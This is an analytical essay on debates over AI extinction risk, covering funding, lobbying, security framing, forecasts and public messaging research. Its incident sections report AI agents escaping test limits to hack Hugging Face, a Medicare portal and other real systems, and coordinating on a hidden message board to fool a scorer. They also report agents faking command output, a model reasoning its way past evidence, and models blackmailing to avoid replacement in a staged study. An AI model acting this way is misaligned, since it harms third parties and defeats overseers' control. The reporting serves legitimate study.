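Concerned researchers depend on donors, which is a good reason to discount their agreement with each other. That dependence does less to explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, since both were famous and well paid long before they spoke up. Donors also don't control everything their grantees write. Transformer published one of the harsher accounts of Coefficient's influence, and disclosed in it that Coefficient is its main funder.

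Academic critics also have blind spots. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many poorly supported bold claims and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. This finding about the papers is useful, but in their introduction they also credit Vice President Vance's ties to Thiel and Marc Andreessen with moving existential risk to the center of American policy, even though Andreessen and Vance had both publicly dismissed such fears.

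### Are the warnings advertising?

A company may benefit from saying that its product could end the world, because the claim makes the product seem powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying people might misuse it. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt, and newspapers gave the model far more attention than they usually gave such research. OpenAI released the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

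Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 50% for a startup with $10 million. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had this kind of advantage in mind in 2023 when they warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". Legislators can avoid the problem by exempting small companies. California applies most of its AI law only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

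The economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern in 1983. Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because their sales went up. Sincere advocates can therefore help people who only want profit. But the bootleggers' profits don't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has for years accused Anthropic of stoking fear for its own benefit. In October 2025 he said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In July 2026 he objected to describing Chinese open models as products of stolen technology. American developers build on those models, and he said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)). After Coxon's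 resignation, he told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)).

That September Sacks also proposed a test of sincerity. He said companies afraid of their own systems should slow down and ask for nothing in return, and that product liability should discipline them instead of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A company that believed its next model might kill everyone would have a strong reason to stop. But if it expected a competitor to build such a model anyway, it would also have a reason to ask for rules that bind both. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would ask for the same rules, so we can't tell from the request which kind of company is asking. Liability works well for ordinary harm, but no company can pay damages worth more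 than it owns, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

The accusation came up again weeks before a public share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. When Evan Hubinger backed Coxon, Axios reported that many people saw his post as either a blunder or fear marketing. Axios disagreed, because Hinton, Musk and Amodei had given similar odds for years. Those earlier estimates show that the fear wasn't invented for the sale, but they don't rule out that the post was timed for it. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is a stronger argument against the marketing explanation, because a company would be unlikely to advertise that. Coxon also gave up valuable shares by leaving when he did.

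An early version of Anthropic's prospectus contained 80 pages of risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). In the final version, Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company fear advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. On November 19, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The share price rose 17% that day (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026).

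Neither the warning nor the share price is much evidence about the risk of extinction. Securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and buyers can sue a company that leaves one out, so the company's lawyers had reason to include the warning whatever its managers believed. An investor who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction might still buy the shares, because any investment pays off only if people survive, and refusing these shares would not make him safer.

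Older evidence suggests the founders believed their own warnings. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, also argues from private conversations that the concern was sincere. It adds that Altman began to play down extinction in public as his company grew, the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's reviewers searched research papers for unflattering implications. Another former researcher said claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

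Transformer describes "safety-washing", in which executives warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the dangerous technology first. Executives can benefit from this argument even if they sincerely believe it, and their sincerity doesn't mean they are right about who should build the technology.

### The money on the other side

AI companies spend heavily to fight the laws that follow from extinction warnings, which they would not do if the warnings were simply good for business. Time reported that OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law in 2023, while Altman was asking the Senate for a licensing agency. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

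In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports replacing state AI laws with light federal rules. NOTUS calls the network's phrase "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for blocking state laws, which Congress twice declined to do in 2025. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among the largest donors. By April 2026, the network had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

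Anthropic pledged $20 million in February to a rival group, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026)). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that another $30 million came from donors the group has not named. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, but such a gift frees other donations for campaigning.

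Groups that favor safety rules had less money than their opponents but spent more at first. By late June, they had spent nearly $28 million on races and their opponents $22 million, Fortune (2026) reported. Much of this went to one Democratic primary in New York, where the candidate Alex Bores had helped write the state's AI safety law. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports more than $8.1 million in spending against him and about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. A Fortune tally that Stan cites found that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest November races lost too. However, Leading the Future had put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

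Because the industry is split, it is hard to argue that warnings serve AI companies in general, but they may still serve one company. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of pushing policies that would benefit itself. A developer that already pays for extensive testing gains when its rivals have to pay too. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that destroy ozone, came to support international limits on them in 1986, when it expected to sell the substitutes. The ozone layer was in danger even though DuPont had an obvious interest in the limits.

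### When a warning becomes a security matter

Defense agencies have more money than any donor, and officials who dismiss a risk as science fiction tend to listen to generals. But military backing also brought the bomb designers at Los Alamos into asteroid defense, and Mellor thinks the field attracted them by telling a story of threat and rescue. With AI, the two main dangers are that officials may decide they have to build a dangerous system before a rival does, or that they may keep the evidence about it secret.

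The United States has a clear example of the push to race China, but only a proposal that points toward secrecy. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the FTX fund and then on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman systems, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He warned that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and that nobody knew how to control it. He concluded that the American government should take charge of building it and stay ahead of China. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Its detailed proposals covered contracts and defense priorities but not how to control the AGI. Any influence the essay had on the commission is conjecture.

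Earlier that year, the small firm Gladstone AI had delivered a report that the State Department commissioned for $250,000. The firm wrote that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". It urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A ban would make the models harder to steal or misuse, but also harder for independent researchers to examine. The department said the report did not represent the government's views, and Congress did not act on the proposal.

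Security agencies are also customers of AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early the next year it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An agency that depends on an AI system has reason to object to limits on it, including limits the developer considers necessary for safety.

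In Britain, the security framing did more to make claims of catastrophic AI risk credible. The 2023 task force that became the AI Security Institute had the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board, which brought expertise in hacking and weapons that few academics have. The institute has kept studying loss of control over AI under its new name. But when it published test results for five leading models in May 2024, it identified them only by color, so readers could not tell which company's model had done badly. In February 2025, Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, partly because it thought the text did not adequately address national security.

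The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the distinction that occupied British and American officials is hard to draw in Chinese. In 2024 a standards committee under China's internet regulator issued a framework that listed loss of human control among the possible dangers of AI. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping said AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. In the same speech he called for self-reliance in chips and software. Outsiders can't easily tell which aim gets more of the budget. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, gave about $1.2 million to the Safe AI Forum (Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*), which organizes meetings where Chinese and Western researchers try to agree on what AI systems should never do.

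The dates don't support the claim that extinction warnings started the AI race between the United States and China. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Warnings may have intensified the race since then, as Aschenbrenner hoped his would, but nobody has shown by how much.

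Secrecy is harder to judge. In a national security memorandum on AI from October 2024, President Biden told agencies to test models for dangerous abilities. The memorandum had a classified annex. There is no public record of a government classifying evidence that a model resisted human control, but outsiders would probably not know if one had.

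## Visible AI incidents and the record of predictions

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents had broken into another company's computers, partly because the victim disclosed the attack first. Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It suspected an AI company but did not know which one. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so the next day. Until then, most evidence that models act against their developers' intentions had come from laboratory tests, which were easy to dismiss. The break-in and two other incidents that year are the closest AI has come to a witnessed event.

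### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack by giving each agent a piece of software to attack and a hidden answer to retrieve. It had loosened the models' usual safeguards to see their full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, left each other messages in a shared storage system and broke into Hugging Face's servers. They reached some credentials and internal datasets. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reported that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models.

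A small team from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI (InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026)). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board between July 7 and 13, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

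Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers. But some had read a published paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would reject answers reached by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this, so the agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

Agents had faked the output of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts, though these were trial runs that a reader could easily spot. The investigators saw few signs that agents were trying to deceive people rather than the automatic scorer. OpenAI had limited the investigation to that one week and to the agents' behavior, so the investigators could not judge the company's safeguards or examine how agents later took control of part of OpenAI's own research network, a takeover the company noticed on July 19.

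Politicians responded before any of this was known. On July 22 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to report incidents and to be able to shut down their systems. The White House said that President Trump's technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Representative Jay Obernolte concluded more modestly that the government's own testing center needed more resources (Whitford (2026), in *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*). The Kill Switch Act had not become law by early December.

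California sued OpenAI on November 16. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and wants it to give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. Bonta only has to show that the company broke its promises about safety, so his case does not depend on a theory about extinction.

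### Was it the test or the model?

Many security experts blamed the people who ran the test. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Scientific American that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated to complete the task it was given. Oli Buckley of Loughborough University told Live Science that humans had relaxed the controls and underestimated how well the model would find an unexpected route. Newport blamed OpenAI's sloppiness. Others pointed out that the attack was conspicuous and used old techniques (The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*).

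In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI described its own negligence as proof of how powerful its models are, and that this leads legislators toward kill switches. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, outside audits of test environments and clear liability, none of which requires believing that models are about to go rogue.

She wrote that in July, and the detailed reports of late August strengthened her case. OpenAI acknowledged that these tests lacked the monitors it used on much of its other work. Its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what that meant.

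The test itself was also partly to blame. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later found that the same kind of model could be over 100 times less likely to attack its surroundings when run with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

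Carelessness explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they did so. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then persuaded itself to continue. Others found the same message board, called the hacking unethical and left. The models could evidently recognize, at least some of the time, that the hacking was off limits, but hundreds of agents did it anyway. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but misleading if it means malice.

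Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* sensibly points out that a laboratory can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, took some comfort that the agents were cheating on a test and had not invented a goal of their own, but he expected more such incidents (*OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*).

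### Anthropic revises its first account

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. On July 30 the company reported that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. It later found a fourth incident. In every case the instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior, because the models repeatedly wrote that their environment was simulated.

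In September Anthropic withdrew that reading. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Researchers reran the model from points partway through the incident and edited what it saw. Making its surroundings look more real hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned toward the answer that let it continue, and called this "biased reasoning" combined with recklessness.

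This is better evidence than the transcripts alone because the researchers changed one thing at a time. It also partly weakens the defense that the models were simply misinformed. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, knew its target was a real company and attacked because the name matched the fictional one in the exercise. The model became much less willing to attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it.

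Anthropic stressed that each model worked alone, stuck to its assigned exercise and did not hide what it had done. The company had a strong incentive to say this, and it also chose which episodes to study in depth. It gave METR an extendable eight weeks of access to investigate independently. No government seems to have taken Anthropic to court over these incidents.

Monitoring may not solve the problem. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 episode, but one type, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed it because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

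### The Medicare portal

Both companies had told their models to hack something, but in Australia on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent hacked a system without being told to. The agent, which was running without the safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

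The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reflects poorly on both OpenAI and the government. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12 and e-mailed the agency responsible on September 10, using an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff did not notice the message until the next afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

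Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the delay (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). In November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. Officials also suggested making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese said in the announcement that the breach's direct effects had been minor.

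So the least damaging of these incidents produced the most ambitious official plan. A foreign company had wronged Australians and taken almost three months to tell them, and a politician can act on that without any view about superintelligence. The portal's security is also partly to blame. In *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, Jha (2026) asks how ready government systems are for capable agents. A determined amateur might have found the same weakness. But the breach is hard to explain as the product of a hacking test, so it may be the most informative of the three incidents about how agents behave in ordinary work.

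### What one link can prove

When a comet struck Jupiter in 1994, people saw the process that astronomers feared for Earth. Nobody has seen an AI system try to kill people to keep control of its resources. The incidents of 2026 bear on one step in a longer argument, the claim that capable models will pursue a task in harmful ways their developers did not intend. The argument also requires that such models permanently escape correction, acquire enough power to kill everyone, and do so before anyone stops them.

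A little arithmetic shows who should change their mind, and by how much:

chance of extinction = chance of the first link × chance of all the rest, given the first

Suppose a skeptic gives the first link a probability of 10% and the rest together 5%, which makes 0.5% overall. If the incidents made her certain of the first link, her overall estimate would rise tenfold, to 5%. Someone who already gave the first link 90%, and the rest the same 5%, would go only from 4.5% to 5%. People who mainly doubt the later links have little reason to change their estimates. What happened at Hugging Face, for example, has no bearing on the argument by Richards and colleagues that machines will need people for a long time.

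Even the skeptic should remain far from certain, because the link concerns future systems with far greater abilities and different training. The incidents are also somewhat reassuring. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when staff ended the tests. Turning off the power, Turing's remedy from 1951, still worked, although OpenAI took more than a week to realize that it needed to stop them.

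AI researchers had no record comparable to the astronomers' craters, so they may have learned more from a week of agent transcripts than astronomers learned from the comet. The transcripts, however, showed outsiders much less of the feared disaster than the comet did.

Counting incidents does not yet give a useful rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but most of those runs gave the model no particular reason to leave the exercise. In an imitation of the exercise that went wrong, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A useful rate would depend on how often people will put models in such situations. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log misbehavior systematically and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst cases.

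### Demonstrations that researchers stage

Before 2026, advocates mostly relied on staged demonstrations. The best known came from Anthropic in June 2025. Researchers had each model handle e-mail at a fictional company, including messages showing that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and models from other companies behaved similarly.

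The researchers had deliberately left few other options, so the result shows that the models were capable of blackmail but not how often they would resort to it. A model might also treat such a tidy plot as a story and write the obvious next scene. To check this, Anthropic asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it said it was being tested. This is some evidence that the model wasn't just continuing a story, and rather strong evidence that a model's conduct in tests it recognizes can't be trusted.

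Newstex's *From simulation to reality* contrasts this study, in which researchers nudged the models, with the break-in at Hugging Face, where it says the models acted fully autonomously. That overstates their autonomy, because OpenAI had removed safeguards and assigned hacking tasks, some of which may have been impossible, and any of these choices could count as a nudge. Unlike the blackmail study, the break-in had a victim that did not know about the experiment and had no stake in the result.

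Researchers who try to study a real incident soon end up recreating it. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 episode for two newer models, the models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. It was in fact simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

### Five forecasts

Incidents show what models do now, not whether they will later cause extinction. One way to judge people who claim they will is to look at their earlier predictions. These five had exact or approximate dates.

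| Year | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Eliezer Yudkowsky: nanotechnology able to wipe out humanity by 2010 | Wrong |
| 2019 | OpenAI: GPT-2 may be too easy to misuse to release in full | Mostly wrong about GPT-2, partly right about its successors |
| January 2022 | Yann LeCun: no model trained only on text will learn simple facts about moving objects | Wrong within about a year |
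| 2022 | Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It happened in July 2025 |
| 2025 | *AI 2027*: superhuman programmers in March 2027, superintelligence by the end of that year | Undecided |

Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made his forecast, and he later disowned much of what he had written at that age. The forecast still counts as part of his record because the reasoning was similar to his later reasoning about AI. He expected a powerful technology to arrive suddenly and kill everyone by default.

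OpenAI had worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, but found no strong evidence that they did. In May 2024 it reported that it had shut down five covert propaganda campaigns that used its models, which were by then much better than GPT-2. None of the campaigns seemed to have reached many more people by using them. OpenAI had foreseen a real misuse several years early but seems to have overestimated how much damage it would do.

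LeCun, a firm skeptic about AI catastrophe, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves the object on it. The prediction was an unusually clear failure, since ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of that year. Slow progress in robotics gives some support to his broader argument that language is a poor substitute for experience of the physical world.

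The mathematics forecast comes from the 2022 tournament that compared superforecasters with AI experts. The experts did better, but they also thought olympiad gold by 2025 was unlikely, giving it an 8.6% chance. A single surprise doesn't discredit the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast, since about one in 43 events with that probability should happen. The Forecasting Research Institute later compared the participants' answers on many short-term questions and found no clear relation between accuracy and concern about extinction, so the results don't show whose view of that risk to believe.

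*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The main events it predicts are still in the future. In the scenario's January 2027, a company finds that its newest model could probably hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped. In reality, OpenAI's agents hacked into servers six months before that date, but nobody has reported that they copied themselves. METR found in November that AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Human researchers still direct that research.

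Five forecasts are far too few to rank the two camps, and anyone can pick ones that embarrass the other side. Skeptics have more often been wrong about what AI would be able to do, while people who warned of catastrophe have more often been wrong about how soon it would cause great harm. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, critics once said AI would need "magic" to get billions of dollars of computing power, which companies then bought. This record is a reason to doubt skeptics who rely on some ability being far away, but it does not settle whether that ability would lead to disaster once it arrives.

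### Missed dates and successful precautions

No one would survive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction, so every such forecast that people can look back on will have failed. The long list of failed doomsday predictions is therefore weaker evidence against new ones than it looks. For the same reason, people who forecast extinction can build a good record only by making smaller predictions along the way.

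The more confident a forecaster was of an AI catastrophe, the more credibility he should lose if a decade passes without one. Evan Hubinger, for example, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Someone who said exactly 10% gave a 90% chance that everyone would still be alive in 2036. If everyone is, his credibility relative to someone who said 0.1% should be multiplied by 0.90 ÷ 0.999, a fall of about a tenth. For someone who said 90%, the factor is 0.10 ÷ 0.999, a fall of about nine-tenths.

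When Kokotajlo published "AI 2027", his own median estimate was already later than that year, and by the end of 2025 he had moved it to around 2030. Newspapers reported the change as an expert postponing the end of humanity. Coxon wrote that AI developers thought AI might kill everyone before 2030, and few people who remember the year will remember the "might". Astronomers made a similar mistake about an asteroid in 1998, but they could show by calculation that it would miss. AI forecasters have no such calculation to show that an alarm was false, so the claim gradually becomes more embarrassing.

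A warning can also look mistaken because people listened to it. Before January 1, 2000, companies and governments spent about $300 billion repairing software that stored years as two digits. Very little broke, and many people decided that the experts had fooled them. The best way to check is to compare the results with those of people who took fewer precautions. Italy did much less than the United States and also had few failures, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. However, Italian firms benefited from software that others had already repaired.

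OpenAI's concern about misuse of GPT-2 is easier to check. The company delayed releasing the full model, but two graduate students published their own version in August 2019, and OpenAI released the original three months later. No wave of misuse followed, so the delay can't be what prevented one. OpenAI's caution was sincere but proved to be a false alarm, whether or not it also brought the company publicity.

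After the Hugging Face break-in in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and required monitors on far more of its work. If 2027 passes without another serious incident, critics will say that the alarm was overdone, and OpenAI will say that the precautions worked. Records of what the monitors stopped could help settle the dispute. They would support OpenAI if the monitors had blocked many attempts to break out, and the critics if monitors tested by outsiders had blocked almost none. Neither side can use those records unless OpenAI publishes them or a law like the one Australia is planning requires it to.

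## How people respond to warnings of AI extinction

Most people encounter the claim that AI could cause human extinction in headlines or social media posts, and researchers have only recently begun to test how such messages affect readers. The largest experiments so far test the criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing.

### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

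*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that two political scientists in Zurich ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines and opening lines about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject rather than tone.

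The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised the rating of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points.

One result suggested that warnings of catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and in the larger third experiment the rating rose slightly. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no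 effect, so the result is probably noise.

The control group read no headlines, so part of the effect may come from reading anything about AI. The bigger limitation is that people who rate harms one at a time can worry about all of them, whereas legislatures and funders have to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts the result as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals from other harms, but says it leaves open how the warnings affect institutions' agendas and funding.

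### What a single reading or talk can change

A longer text can worsen people's general opinion of AI without clearly convincing them of the extinction argument. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly compared descriptions of AI that made it sound human with descriptions that did not, and found that the difference hardly mattered. To check that one reading could change opinions at all, they also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterward, these participants judged AI's effect on society much less favorably. Their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if opinion had changed than if it had not.

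The evidence was inconclusive on whether the reading changed people's views about losing control of AI. The researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which may have hidden a real shift. They also changed the questions about safety testing, which could partly explain the apparent fall in readers' confidence in testing. They compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, not with people who had read something else.

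Live argument may be more persuasive. At the Harvard event in March 2026, a talk and debate about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 89 people answered surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered them. The audience was self-selected, and there was no comparison group. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts suggests that the argument is most persuasive the first time someone hears it.

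None of these researchers went back weeks later to see whether the changes had lasted.

### The messenger, the number and the word

People planning a warning about AI extinction must decide who should deliver it, what probability to give and whether to say "extinction" or something milder. No published experiment seems to have varied any of these in such a warning while keeping the rest of the message the same. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Detecting a difference of five percentage points in support between two versions would require about 1,600 people for each.

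The closest evidence on wording compares messages about different subjects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

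This method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message might persuade people. The researchers also work for organizations that campaign or advise on AI, and they argue in the paper for talking about everyday harms instead. They wrote it before Coxon's thread showed that a warning of extinction could attract enormous attention, although reading a post takes less effort than contacting a representative.

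The best evidence on messengers comes from focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In late July, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and participants no longer saw talk of catastrophe as fearmongering. Most had never heard of the incident, although members of Congress had been proposing laws about it for weeks.

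The firm also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to versions at random, so the break-in may have had less effect than it was credited with. Participants in the first round supported the proposed rules, including a kill switch and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they feared catastrophe. Slovic found roughly the reverse for asteroids, as people believed the scientists but distrusted the plans.

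The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, apparently to make sense of the story. Such films once made the claim laughable but may now help people understand it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, said "People relate to that" when he brought up *The Terminator* with the Associated Press that fall.

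Researchers have randomized whether a scientist or a journalist delivers a message about AI, but the message was about AI's effect on the environment rather than extinction. To test the effect of question wording, YouGov asked three groups in 2023 whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 58% among people given no arguments, 61% among those given an argument for the pause, and 60% among those given arguments on both sides.

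### What climate messages and endorsements suggest

Climate researchers have tested messages about expert agreement far more thoroughly. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Others also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither statement.

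The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The 97% message improved people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47, making the average reader more accurate than about 68% of the control group. It strengthened their own beliefs about climate change by no more than 0.10, making the average reader's beliefs stronger than those of about 54% of the control group. Worry rose by 0.05, which could be due to chance, and support for public action did not directly change. Adding that scientists call climate change a crisis made no further difference.

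For AI, this suggests that people can learn what experts think without changing their own minds very much, and that a stronger word may add little. However, the comparison has two problems. The climate message worked best on people who had not heard it before, and fewer people know what AI researchers think, so there may be more room to persuade them. But AI researchers have no consensus like the 97% agreement among climate scientists. An honest message would have to say that AI Impacts' respondents split about evenly over whether the risk was at least 10%, and people who had assumed that the experts agreed might become less worried.

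AI researchers who call for laws also risk their own credibility. In a 2017 study of this risk in climate science, John Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements from a fictional scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to a demand for a particular policy. The scientist lost no credibility when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but lost some when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists in general stayed the same across all six statements.

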